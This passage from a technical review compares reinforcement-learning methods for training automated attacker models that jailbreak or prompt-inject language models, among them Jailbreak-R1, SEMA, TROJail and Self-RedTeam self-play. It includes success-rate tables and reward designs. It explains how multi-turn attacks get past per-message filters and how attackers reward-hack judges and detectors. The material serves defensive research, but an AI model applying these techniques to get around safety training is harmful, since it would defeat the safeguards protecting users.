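| Untrained, given an example | 1% | not reported | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary RL | 96% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, single attempts | 89% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 3% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
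| The same, rewarded for style | 79% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

If flagged replies count as successes, OpenAI's method succeeded somewhat less often than ordinary RL but produced much more varied attacks. Ordinary RL succeeded almost every time, using almost the same attack. The difference in success disappears when successes are counted by goal, because both ordinary RL and the repeated-attempt attackers succeeded at least once in ten attempts on every goal.

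The curiosity-driven baseline is harder to judge. Its success rate varied by about 42 percentage points either way across the three runs, and its attacks looked fairly uniform to the researchers despite their diversity score. But OpenAI's version compared each attack only with those from the last ten batches, not with the attacker's whole history as Hong and colleagues intended. OpenAI also used the reward weights they suggested, which may not have suited GPT-4 Turbo.

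OpenAI's method does much worse in the column for assigned goals. Most of its successful attacks drew a harmful reply, but not the one the attacker was asked to get. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) presents the method as a source of attacks for both safety training and evaluation. A developer who wants to know whether a model will explain a particular crime learns little from an attack that drew a harmful reply about something else.

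Beutel and colleagues report that the attacker mostly optimised for the Moderation API and largely ignored the question about the goal. This strategy is sensible because the success score averages the two results. An attack that always triggers the classifier but never achieves the goal scores 0.5. An attack aimed at the goal, which either passes both tests or fails both, has to work more than half the time to score higher on average. Multiplying the two scores would remove this shortcut, but the attacker would then get almost no reward until it found attacks that passed both tests.

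The jailbreak results therefore provide little evidence in favour of the generated questions. The researchers also tested removing parts of the reward, with one run per configuration. An attacker trained with the questions but without the similarity term was about as repetitive as one trained with ordinary RL. The similarity term raised diversity, and repeated attempts raised it further.

Prompt injection is a better test of the questions because they were the only measure of success.

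| Attacker | Success rate per attempt | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given an example | 2% | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Generated goals, single attempts | 32% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Generated goals, repeated attempts | 42% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The same, rewarded for style | 35% | 0.20 | 0.62 |

RL raised success substantially and overall diversity hardly fell, as the argument for separating goals from attacks would predict. The attackers had trained on injections in web pages, but the test was slightly different, with injections in the results of function calls. The evidence for the style reward is weaker, because its advantage over single attempts (0.62 against 0.56) is smaller than the variation between runs. However, only the attackers trained on repeated attempts wrote increasingly varied attacks over their ten tries.

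The reward and the final score came from the same kind of question, so a judge that counted too many attacks as successful would have inflated both. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can succeed by finding weaknesses in the grader rather than the target. They have some anecdotal evidence that narrower questions help, but regard the problem as open.

Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia found a related problem. Their attacker also works from generated goals and criteria, and they designed some of their scorers to reject attacks that cause a different failure from the one being scored. They still identified 274 replies for which the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, credited the attacker with a success even though it hadn't achieved the selected goal. They searched specifically for suspicious cases, so the number doesn't show how common such errors are. An error can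 also influence what the attacker trains on next. The goal generator makes less specific goals available as successes accumulate, and it may return to a goal that the judge wrongly marked as achieved.

### An attacker for goals it has not seen

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted an attacker that a tester could give a new goal by describing it in plain language. They assume no good test for the goal exists during training, although one may later, for evaluation. Existing safety classifiers recognise offensive language and talk of crime fairly well, but their training data includes few examples of malware or of data leaking through a link. An attacker trained against such a classifier can also specialise in whatever is easiest to elicit, such as profanity, and never try to elicit the other behaviours the classifier could detect.

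Their method generates more of the training material than OpenAI's does. For each goal, Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large model from Alibaba, writes specific instances of the goal, ways to disguise a request, and a scoring rubric of five yes-or-no questions about the target's reply. Each training task combines a goal with one instance and one suggested disguise. Fifteen goals, most involving insults, threats, slurs or other offensive language, yielded more than 36,000 training tasks.

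Padmakumar and colleagues then use GRPO to train a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to write the attacks. A judge model applies the rubric to the target's reply, and the attacker receives the lowest reward for malformed output, a higher one for a usable attack that fails and the highest for one that succeeds. The researchers tried both Qwen3-8B and the target as the judge. The target generally worked better, even though it was judging its own replies, and they do not explain why.

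Before training, they compared rubrics from three large models on old test data. When each model applied its own rubrics, all three models' scores matched the results of existing detection programs about equally well. This suggests the choice of model for writing the rubrics was not critical, at least for goals those programs can detect.

NVIDIA's researchers scored attacks on the goals held out of training with detectors from *garak* (2024), an open-source security testing tool in which "probes" send prompts to a model and "detectors" analyse the replies. They used none of its attack prompts. Most of the held-out goals concerned code, such as getting the target to write malware or to import software packages that don't exist. Because both the type of goal and the scoring method changed, this is a harder test of generalisation than OpenAI's, whose held-out goals were of the same broad kinds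 as the training goals.

On new tasks for the training goals, the untrained Qwen3-8B succeeded in 33.89% of attempts and the best trained attacker in 85%. On the unseen goals, the average success rate rose from 20.87% to 29.35%. These gains come from RL rather than better instructions, because the untrained model received the same detailed tasks, including the suggested disguises.

The researchers chose their best attacker, which had trained against Google's Gemma 3 12B, by its results on the training goals. Another attacker, trained against Qwen3-8B, did better on the unseen goals, scoring 37.8%. Choosing an attacker by its results on old goals can therefore miss one that does better on new goals. The 37.8% figure is somewhat flattering, though, because that attacker was singled out after the results on unseen goals were known.

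Training length posed a similar problem. Success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the training data, but on some unseen goals it peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues think the attacker may begin to overfit to the training goals after the first pass.

Some of the shortfall on unseen goals comes from the test itself. On a few goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored 0% because the generated tasks left out something the detector required. For example, one detector looked for an image with a link inside it, but the tasks did not make clear that the target had to produce an image. Including these zeros in the average understates the attackers' ability.

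### One detector and many rubrics

The malware detector was unreliable in a different way, since it checks only whether a reply contains code. No program can reliably tell malware from legitimate code without knowing how someone will use it. In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each goal and used the detectors directly as rewards. The malware attacker learned to make a vague request for a security script, and any code the target wrote counted as a success. If the attacker's instructions contained an example attack, the attacker sometimes repeated it.

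The researchers saw no significant reward hacking when they used many goals and generated rubrics, and the attacks became more elaborate. They credit the detailed tasks and the varied rubrics. This is plausible, but the later experiment also replaced the detector with a language-model judge, so it is unclear which changes mattered.

The same detector later scored malware, a goal the attacker had not trained on. The attacker therefore had no chance to learn the detector's flaws, but they still affected the results. If a target refused the exact request but supplied some related code, the detector would record a success. It also missed real code, especially in Python and in languages its patterns don't cover, and recorded those replies as failures. Without human review, it is unclear which kind of error was more common.

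Generated rubrics also have weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a judge to score each answer against a rubric. Three stronger models then checked the judge's scores. The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. Both judges tended to accept answers that met half of a two-part criterion or were only on the right topic.

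NVIDIA's best attacker trained on the verdicts of a 12-billion-parameter judge. The 85% success rate comes from a much larger judge, which should catch many of the smaller one's mistakes. But both judges used the same rubrics, so the larger one could not detect anything that the rubric questions didn't cover. This problem may be milder in red teaming than in medicine, because the judge scores the target's responses, which the attacker can influence only indirectly.

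### What happened to diversity

Successful attacks from NVIDIA's model before RL were slightly more varied, on average, than those from the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, though, the more successful ones also wrote more varied successful attacks. Perez and colleagues saw the opposite as they weakened their KL penalty. This is probably partly because NVIDIA's attackers often used the instance and the disguise they received, so much of the variety in their attacks came from the larger model that had written the tasks.

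Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity reward that favoured attacks unlike a fixed collection Qwen3-8B had written before training. The reward made training collapse in one setup but helped in another, where the successful attacks were more varied than even the untrained model's.

The way they combined the rewards may have contributed to the collapse. They added the diversity reward to the success reward with equal weight, so a failed attack could still be rewarded for being unusual. GRPO can magnify small differences in this reward. Suppose four attacks all fail and their diversity scores are 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.51. The third attack then receives an advantage of 1.60, close to the 1.73 that a single success among four would receive without the diversity reward, so the attacker would learn to be unusual even though every attack failed.

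OpenAI's multiplied reward favors unusual attacks that fail much less than an added reward does, because a success score near zero brings the whole reward close to zero. NVIDIA's researchers did not test a multiplied reward, and they lacked the computing power to try other weights for the added one. All their reported results, including the collapse, come from single runs.

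## Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning in Jailbreak-R1 and SEMA

NVIDIA's attacker could skip SFT because the model already succeeded on about a third of its attempts before training. Most models succeed less often at first. Some refuse to write attacks because their developers trained them to be safe too. Others ignore the required format, so the training program can't find a prompt to send, or write a fluent prompt about something other than the goal. None of these attempts earns a reward, so RL has no successful attacks to reinforce.

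Supervised fine-tuning shows the model what a usable attempt looks like. If the examples include only attacks that worked, the model also learns to prefer those kinds of attack, so it is already unlikely to try other kinds when RL begins.

*PsychJail* (2026), a paper on attackers that use persuasion over several turns, tries to keep the two lessons separate. Its fine-tuning stage keeps any example that follows the required format and names a tactic from a fixed list, whether or not the attack succeeded, and leaves the choice between tactics to RL. Without this stage, according to the paper, most early attempts are wasted because the program can't parse them. The attacker starts with no preferred tactic but is still limited to those on the list.

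Jailbreak-R1 and SEMA differ mainly in the source of their fine-tuning examples. Jailbreak-R1 uses jailbreaks that other people collected, while SEMA uses attempts that its own attacker model generated before fine-tuning.

### Jailbreak-R1 stage by stage

Guo and colleagues built Jailbreak-R1 from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it in three stages. It writes a single prompt per attempt and can't adjust to the target's reply.

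| Stage | Method | What the attacker learns from | Role of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | SFT | About 2,000 example attacks | None |
| Warm-up | RL | Reward for staying on the goal and for variety | None |
| Enhanced jailbreak | RL | Reward for success, with a bonus for variety | Replies from weakened copies |

For the cold start, Guo and colleagues took a public collection of jailbreaks, removed those that no longer matched their stated goal, and chose a varied selection from the rest. They then had the Qwen model use the strategies in these examples to write attacks in its own words, with a short plan before each one, and fine-tuned it on the results. Asking the untrained model to think before writing an attack did not improve its results, but a model fine-tuned on examples with plans did much better than one fine-tuned without them.

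In the warm-up, the attacker practises writing prompts that nobody answers. A small classifier checks whether each prompt still pursues the assigned goal, and the reward is

warm-up reward = consistency + variety

The consistency score is 1 for a prompt that passes the check and 0 for one that fails. For the variety score, the program ranks the passing prompts in each group by how much they differ from one another in wording and meaning, and the most unusual prompt scores highest. A prompt that fails the check also scores 0 for variety, so the attacker can't raise its score by changing the subject.

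Ranking suits GRPO because the passing prompts in a group always get different ranks, which gives the attacker something to learn. But ranks ignore how much the prompts differ, so four nearly identical prompts receive the same spread of rewards as four that have little in common.

In the last stage, a successful attack earns 1 plus its variety score and a failed attack earns 0, so this bonus, unlike NVIDIA's added diversity term, can't reward an unusual failure. But the attacker gets no reward when every attempt fails. Guo and colleagues therefore made three copies of the target, weakened the refusal training of each to a different degree, and trained the attacker on the weakest copy first. This makes successes common early on and harder to get as the attacker improves. A developer can easily make such copies of its own model, but an outsider can't make them of a model that is available only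 as a service.

### What each stage contributes

Guo and colleagues also trained Jailbreak-R1-Zero, a version that skipped the cold start and went straight to RL. In their comparison of the stages, omitting the cold start lowered the success rate by 10.1% and diversity by 10.7%. In the main results, the full attacker succeeded on an average of 65.2% of goals across eight targets, compared with 55.9% for the Zero version.

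The cold start's effect varied widely by target. It added 16.5 percentage points against both Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 8B. Against Vicuna-7B, the easiest target, the Zero version did slightly better, at 91.5% versus 89.5%. Perhaps an attacker can discover for itself what works on a poorly defended model and needs examples only for better-defended ones. But the results fit this explanation loosely at best, since the cold start added just five points against Claude 3.5, the hardest target for the full attacker.

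The gain in diversity is more surprising, since one would expect imitation to narrow an attacker's range. Guo and colleagues think that without prior knowledge of jailbreaks, RL settles on the first few approaches that work. Examples of many approaches give it more to choose from. However, the diversity score measures differences in wording and meaning, so an attacker could score well using only strategies from its examples. The result therefore doesn't show whether the attacker can find new ones.

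The warm-up contributed less. Adding it barely changed the success rate, but the attacker needed fewer attempts per success. Leaving it out made the finished attacker's prompts slightly less varied. This fits the warm-up's purpose of keeping prompts focused on the goal.

The evidence for the weakened targets is harder to interpret. The reward rose steadily when Guo and colleagues trained against the weakened copies, but not when they trained against the ordinary target from the start. However, an easier target yields more reward whether or not the attacker is improving, so the reward curves can't show which method produces the better attacker. A fairer test would compare the two finished attackers on the same ordinary targets.

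They also tried a little extra training against one target at a time. Training against Llama 2 7B raised the attacker's success rate on that model by 3.8% and lowered it on Llama 3 8B by 4.3%. Both changes are small, but they suggest that some of what an attacker learns is specific to its target.

### Planning a whole conversation

Over several turns, an attacker can build a context in which the target answers a request it would refuse if sent alone. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft Research and the University of Rochester, train an attacker model to write such conversations.

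SEMA writes all of its messages in advance, without seeing any of the target's replies. The training program then sends the messages one at a time, and only the target's last reply counts. This makes the search much smaller, because the attacker has to explore only possible sets of messages, not every combination of messages and replies. Feng and colleagues also argue that reading the replies can lead an attacker astray. If the target steers an early question toward something harmless, an attacker that responds to the reply may follow.

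Feng and colleagues call their supervised stage self-tuning, and it uses no outside jailbreaks. The model writes a batch of conversation plans for each goal, with some help to get past its own refusals. It is then fine-tuned on all of these plans, without any check on whether they would work. Afterwards, the model can write plans in the right format without the help, but it has not learned any new ideas for attacks.

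Some models need this step. When Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B without it, the model kept refusing to write attacks, and its reward never improved.

### Goal drift

An attacker is more likely to drift from its goal in a long conversation. A dialogue meant to extract instructions for breaking into a computer may end in a discussion of the ethics of hacking. The target hasn't refused anything, so a judge that checks only for refusals would record a success.

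SEMA's reward is designed to prevent this. After the last reply, a judge model gives three scores between 0 and 1. Alignment measures how well the reply answers the original request, risk measures how harmful its content is, and detail measures how specific it is. The main reward is

reward = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

and the attacker earns a separate reward for keeping to the format. The scoring guide includes a reply like the one about ethics, with 0.1 for alignment, 0.1 for risk and 0.9 for detail. Its reward is ½ × 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.05. If the alignment factor were missing, the same harmless reply would earn 0.5, because it is long and thorough.

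Multiplying by alignment closes the shortcut that OpenAI's averaged score had left open, and because the scores are graded, partial progress still earns something.

Feng and colleagues tested the reward by training a smaller attacker in three ways. The table gives averages over three targets, with one attempt per goal.

| Reward used in training | Final replies without a refusal phrase | Final replies that gave the requested help |
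|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 86.9% | 67.5% |
| No alignment factor | 89.5% | 50.4% |
| Reward only for avoiding refusal | 99.9% | 0% |

The attacker in the last row learned to ask harmless questions, which no target has a reason to refuse. It scored almost perfectly on the measure it was trained on but never achieved its goal. Dropping only the alignment factor makes refusals slightly rarer but lowers real success by 17 points.

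Drift also affects attackers that weren't trained with a faulty reward. Feng and colleagues tested ActorAttack, an older method that prompts a language model to plan conversations, on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20B. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, 88.3% of its attempts ended without a refusal phrase, but only 6.5% produced the requested help according to the strictest judge.

### RL against two ways of reusing successful attempts

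SEMA's best-known result is an average ASR of 80.1% on AdvBench, with one attempt at each goal. Feng and colleagues compared SEMA with two attackers built from the same base model but trained without RL. Both went through three rounds of writing groups of conversation plans, scoring them against the target, and training on the results. The SFT variant trained on the successful plans. The other variant used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trained it on pairs of plans to make the successful plan in each pair more likely relative to the failed one.

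| Attacker | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | AdvBench average | HarmBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT variant | 38.5% | 23.8% | 30.6% | 31.0% | 24.6% |
| DPO variant | 32.3% | 16.5% | 21.0% | 23.3% | 26.8% |
| SEMA | 79.9% | 77.2% | 83.3% | 80.1% | 75.0% |

All three attackers learned from the target's behaviour, so this experiment doesn't compare RL with plain imitation. The SFT variant trains only on its successful attempts and treats them all alike. DPO also uses the failures, but not how much better one plan was than another. GRPO uses the size of the reward and updates the attacker throughout training, so each new attempt builds on what the attacker learned from earlier ones. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Feng and colleagues describe SFT as consistently stronger than DPO, which is true on AdvBench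 but not for the HarmBench averages.

SEMA trained on 80% of the AdvBench goals, and its headline figure covers all of them. Memorising the training goals could have inflated that figure, but results on the remaining 20% were very close to those on the rest. SEMA was also tested on HarmBench, which it had not trained on. The drop there looks small partly because the HarmBench column uses a more lenient judge. Under the judge used for AdvBench, SEMA's HarmBench average is about 49%.

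The choice of training target made a large difference in SEMA. A three-billion-parameter attacker trained against Llama 3.2 3B averaged 67.5% on AdvBench and 54.5% on HarmBench. Trained against the larger and better-defended Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 79.0% and about 73%. This is consistent with Jailbreak-R1's use of weakened targets if attackers learn more from a harder target, as long as they still succeed sometimes. SEMA's graded reward and self-tuning gave its attacker enough to learn from on the harder model, while Jailbreak-R1, with an all-or-nothing judge, needed easier targets to get started.

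SEMA does without outside examples, but Feng and colleagues report that each trained attacker still settles into a narrow style. Another training run can produce a different style, even with the same data and models. Conversations pooled from 14 attackers scored 0.38 for variety, between ActorAttack (0.288) and X-Teaming (0.466), which plans many strategies in advance. A single SEMA attacker would presumably score lower. A developer who wants broad coverage could train several attackers or add one of the diversity rewards that Feng and colleagues leave for future work.

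### When RL undoes the supervised stage

An attacker that writes every message in advance can't change course when a message goes badly. It also can't stop once the target has complied, so the remaining messages are wasted or even push the target back toward refusal. The same team's follow-up, *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trains an attacker that reads each reply and decides whether to continue.

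The decision to stop or continue was hard to learn. Within one or two RL updates, the attacker either always stopped after one message or never stopped, and it never recovered. Neither penalizing long conversations nor adding a bonus for stopping after a success prevented this.

An added supervised stage trained the attacker on conversations labelled with the correct decision at every turn. This gave it a sensible starting point, but ordinary RL still destroyed what it had learned. Across runs with identical settings but different random seeds, one attacker learned to always stop and another learned to never stop.

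A little arithmetic shows why rewards can't repair the damage. Suppose the attacker stops with probability p. On average, a basic policy gradient changes its inclination to stop in proportion to

p × (1 − p) × (reward for stopping − reward for continuing)

When p is 0.001, the first two factors multiply to about 0.001. Even a large reward for stopping has almost no effect, because the attacker rarely stops and so rarely receives it. Supervised training doesn't depend on the attacker trying the right action. If the label is "stop", the update is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.999.

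The remedy was to keep supervised training going during RL:

total loss = RL loss + α × decision loss

The RL part rewards attacks that work. The decision part, weighted by α, compares the attacker's choice at each turn with the correct choice, which depends on whether the target's latest reply already met the goal. The supervised stage alone had been too weak because RL soon overwrote what the attacker learned in it.

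With this change, the attacker succeeded on 76.0% of AdvBench goals against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with one attempt per goal and an average of three turns. The best attacker with a plan fixed in advance succeeded on 54.8% and always used seven turns. The team also tested four better-defended models: GPT-oss-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An attacker trained only on Llama 3.1 8B did poorly against these, so they trained a separate attacker against each one. These attackers averaged a 59.6% success rate on HarmBench, 13.8 percentage points above the best earlier method. Published conversational attacks still work on some of the strongest models of 2026, at least when the attacker is trained against the target model.

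### Which message earned the reward?

Working out which messages helped a five-message attack succeed is an example of the credit assignment problem. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes the usual way of extending GRPO to conversations, in which the outcome of the whole conversation determines the advantage. Every message therefore gets the same credit, even one that nearly ruined the attack.

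Some earlier attackers avoided the problem by treating every turn as a separate attack and rewarding whichever message drew the most harmful immediate reply. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *TROJail* that this undervalues early messages that look harmless and draw harmless replies, even though later success may depend on them. Their attacker, which they also call RL-MTJail, reads the target's replies as it goes and combines a reward for the final reply with two rewards for the turns along the way.

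The extra rewards were based on experiments with existing conversations. Inserting a moderately harmful message partway through improved the final result, but inserting one that was too harmful triggered refusals from the target and made the result much worse than inserting nothing. In successful attacks, the target's replies moved steadily closer in meaning to the original goal, whereas in failed ones they did not. The harmfulness of the replies was little help in predicting success early, because it rose sharply only at the last turn.

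The reward for turn t is therefore the sum of two parts:

- the harmfulness of the reply, or 0 if the target refused
- (t ÷ number of turns) × the cosine similarity between the reply and the goal

The second part grows toward the end of the conversation, so staying on the subject matters most in the later replies. The training program standardises these scores across the group and credits each message with the scores from its own turn and all later turns. It then multiplies the result by a weight λ and adds it to the advantage from the final outcome.

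Suppose a successful conversation has an outcome advantage of 1 and standardised turn scores of 0.5, −1 and 1, where the second message drew a refusal. The sums from each turn onward are 0.5, 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the three advantages are 1.25, 1 and 1.5. The second message gets the least credit, but it still gets some because the conversation recovered and succeeded. If every conversation in a group failed with the same final score, the outcome advantages would all be zero, but the turn scores would still distinguish better messages from worse ones.

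Xiong and colleagues compared the approaches on three sets of goals, counting a goal as achieved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The table shows averages over the three sets.

| Target | Reward for the final reply only | With rewards for each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.1% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 77.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.0% | 94.3% |
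| Average | 81.4% | 86.2% |

Intermediate rewards added 4.8 points on average, with nearly two-thirds of the gain coming from Gemma and almost none from Llama and Qwen. Xiong and colleagues ran their ablation on Gemma, where the attacker scored 75.5% with only the part that discourages refusals and 70.4% with only the part that measures similarity to the goal. The first part is more useful, at least on Gemma, where the intermediate rewards helped most. For comparison, MTSA, the stronger of the two attackers they tested that optimise each turn separately, averaged 67.3%. Learning from the outcome of whole conversations seems to matter more than dividing credit precisely among turns, although MTSA also differs from their attacker in other ways.

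Similarity to the goal is an imperfect guide, because a reply that explains why a request is dangerous may use many of the same words as an answer to it. The reward for the final reply limits how far an attacker can exploit this. *MJ* (2026) takes a more general approach, giving each turn its own signal that combines immediate progress with its effect on later turns.

### What single-message tests miss

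Xiong and colleagues say they aim partly to show that single-message tests are an inadequate measure of robustness. Against GPT-4.1-mini on AdvBench, sending the harmful requests directly succeeded 1% of the time. The best single-message attack reached about 31%, and Jailbreak-R1, which gains more from repeated attempts, reached 15%. SEMA, which spreads its attack over several messages, reached 83.3%.

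Those attackers differ in more than the number of messages, and a good single-message attack can come close. On HarmBench, ADV-LLM succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 69.2% of the time with one message, and SEMA 70.6% with several. But ADV-LLM had trained on HarmBench against a close relative of that target. On AdvBench, its success rate against GPT-4.1-mini was only 6.7%. Feng and colleagues' ablation is a cleaner comparison because it changed only the maximum number of messages allowed in training. Success rose substantially as that maximum increased from one to seven and fell at ten, perhaps because their small attacker couldn't write good plans of that length.

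Checking each message separately, like testing with single messages, can miss attacks that depend on several messages. Feng and colleagues describe a successful attack in which the final question looks innocuous on its own and becomes harmful only in light of the earlier ones. A filter that checks one message at a time would probably not block it, so the defender has to judge the whole conversation or the model's reply.

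The steady movement toward the attacker's goal that Xiong and colleagues observed might also serve as a warning sign, though they did not test it as a defence. It would be hard to use because the attacker's goal isn't known in advance, and honest conversations also tend to become more specific as they go on.

Xiong and colleagues trained their attacker with a limit of five turns, but its success kept rising when they allowed more in testing. Its success levelled off after about four turns against Mistral and Qwen, but climbed more slowly against Llama. Testing with a short limit can therefore make a well-defended model look safer than it is, because an attacker needs more turns to jailbreak it.

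Developers can easily replay attacks written in advance. When Feng and colleagues replayed the SEMA conversations that had worked on Qwen2.5 3B, 92.6% also worked on GPT-4.1-mini. A stored set of conversations can inexpensively show whether an update has made a model more vulnerable. It can't show how well the model would resist an attacker that reads its replies, an ability that raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V4-Flash by more than 20 percentage points.

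## Training attacker and defender together in academic studies

A developer can also train a model on a stored collection of attacks, but the model can overfit by learning to refuse only prompts with features those attacks share, such as a particular kind of story. Once the model refuses every attack in the collection, it can learn nothing more from them.

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues at the University of New South Wales measured this kind of overfitting in *CHASE* (2026). They gave two copies of Llama 3.1 8B the same defensive training, except that one copy learned from attacks generated by PAIR and the other from attacks written by a model they had trained with RL. They then tested both copies against five attack methods. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores, where a refusal scores 0 and any other reply scores up to 1, depending on how convincing and specific it is.

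| Attack method | Original model | Trained on PAIR's attacks | Trained on the RL attacker's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Training on PAIR's attacks worked very well against PAIR, but it lowered the average score across the other four methods by only 9%, compared with 51% for the copy trained on the RL attacker's attacks. Both sets of attacks were fixed before the defenders trained on them, so the experiment shows that the choice of attacks matters but doesn't test whether the attacker should keep learning while the defender trains.

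When the attacker and defender train simultaneously, the attacker keeps learning. Once the defender refuses one kind of attack, the attacker has to look for another, which the defender must then learn to refuse. OpenAI's GPT-Red applies this idea at industrial scale, but the academic versions are small enough to study in detail.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method first posted in June 2025 that uses a single model as attacker and defender. Each round begins with a plain request, either harmful or benign. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to make it harder to recognise as harmful, or a benign one to make it look suspicious. As the defender, it then answers the rewritten request. The model reasons in each role without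 access to its reasoning from the other.

A separate classifier checks whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns points for giving harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests, and for answering benign ones. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, so the game is zero-sum. Without benign requests, the defender could win every round by refusing.

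The researchers found it particularly important to standardise the advantages separately for each role. If the defender wins most rounds, its rewards are mostly high and the attacker's mostly low. Standardising both roles' advantages together would then reinforce almost anything the model wrote as defender and discourage almost anything it wrote as attacker.

### The equilibrium argument

Liu, Jiang and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about an idealised version of the game:

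min over the attacker, max over the defender, of E[r(prompt, reply)]

The reward r is −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one. A plain refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it earns 0. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The theorem states that at any such equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. The proof is short:

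1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt x.
2. An attacker that always sent x would bring the expected reward down to −1.
3. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching to x, so the expected reward must already be −1.
4. The defender could then raise it to at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that this was an equilibrium.

The argument assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, that the judge recognises every unsafe reply, and that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt. If the defender samples its replies instead, the same steps show only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0. For example, if a safe, helpful reply earned 0.5, the average would still be 0 with a third of the replies unsafe.

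Training may never reach an equilibrium. Each update improves a player's results against its current opponent, and the two players can keep countering each other without settling, as in rock-paper-scissors. Liu, Jiang and colleagues say in an appendix that their theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. Their attacker also has to rewrite the request it is given, and a KL penalty keeps the attacker near its starting point. If the attacker never finds a dangerous prompt, the defender gets no practice refusing it.

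The actual rewards add points for following the required format and for keeping harmful requests harmful and benign ones benign. These points fall outside the zero-sum game, so the researchers reinterpret them as limits on the strategies each player may use, and argue that the theorem still applies. But one of these limits forbids the defender from refusing benign requests, which rules out the defender in step 4 because it refuses everything. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers benign ones safely, if the permitted strategies include one.

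Even if the attacker and defender reached a real equilibrium, the defender would be safe only by the judge's standards. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge as a third player, on the grounds that a fixed evaluator can't be relied on for long-term safety training.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to the zero-sum design. If the attacker earns whatever the defender loses, it can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. Their method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker for getting the defender to help with a harmful request or refuse a benign one. It also uses separate models for the attacker and defender, because a model that writes harmful attacks when prompted can't be a safe defender.

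### What self-play added

The main ablation in the Self-RedTeam paper uses Qwen2.5 14B. The first two results columns show how often disguised harmful requests from two benchmarks succeeded. The next two show how often the model answered benign requests that resemble harmful ones, so lower numbers mean more over-refusal. AlpacaEval estimates how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4o's, after adjusting for length.

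| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Benign WildJailbreak answered | Benign XSTest answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with SFT | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with SFT | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

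Self-play made the model much harder to attack than training the defender alone, though the model also refused slightly more benign WildJailbreak prompts. In both cases, RL badly damaged the model's ability to hold ordinary conversations. Mixing in SFT on the original model's answers repaired that ability but made the model somewhat less robust.

The defender-only model is a weak stand-in for one trained on fixed jailbreaks. It appears to have trained on undisguised requests, so some of the difference may come from seeing any disguised requests at all. Paulus and colleagues ran a closer test in AdvGame by letting the attacker learn the required format but not how to attack better. The resulting defender was equally capable but less safe, which supports continuing to train the attacker.

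Self-play also produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied in meaning than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 tactics, 86.3% of the fixed-defender attacks fell under one tactic, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks. The effective number of tactics was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the fixed-defender attacks. Private reasoning seems to contribute to this variety, since self-play without it produced the least varied attacks.

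Llama 3.1 8B also became more robust, but its helpfulness declined more. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. The share of benign WildJailbreak prompts it answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6%, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. Without private reasoning, the model answered only 52.8% of those benign prompts.

None of these models reached the theorem's safe equilibrium. By the end of training, almost all the defender's replies to its own attacker were harmless, but PAIR succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. The training game has a single turn, so the defender never trained against such attacks.

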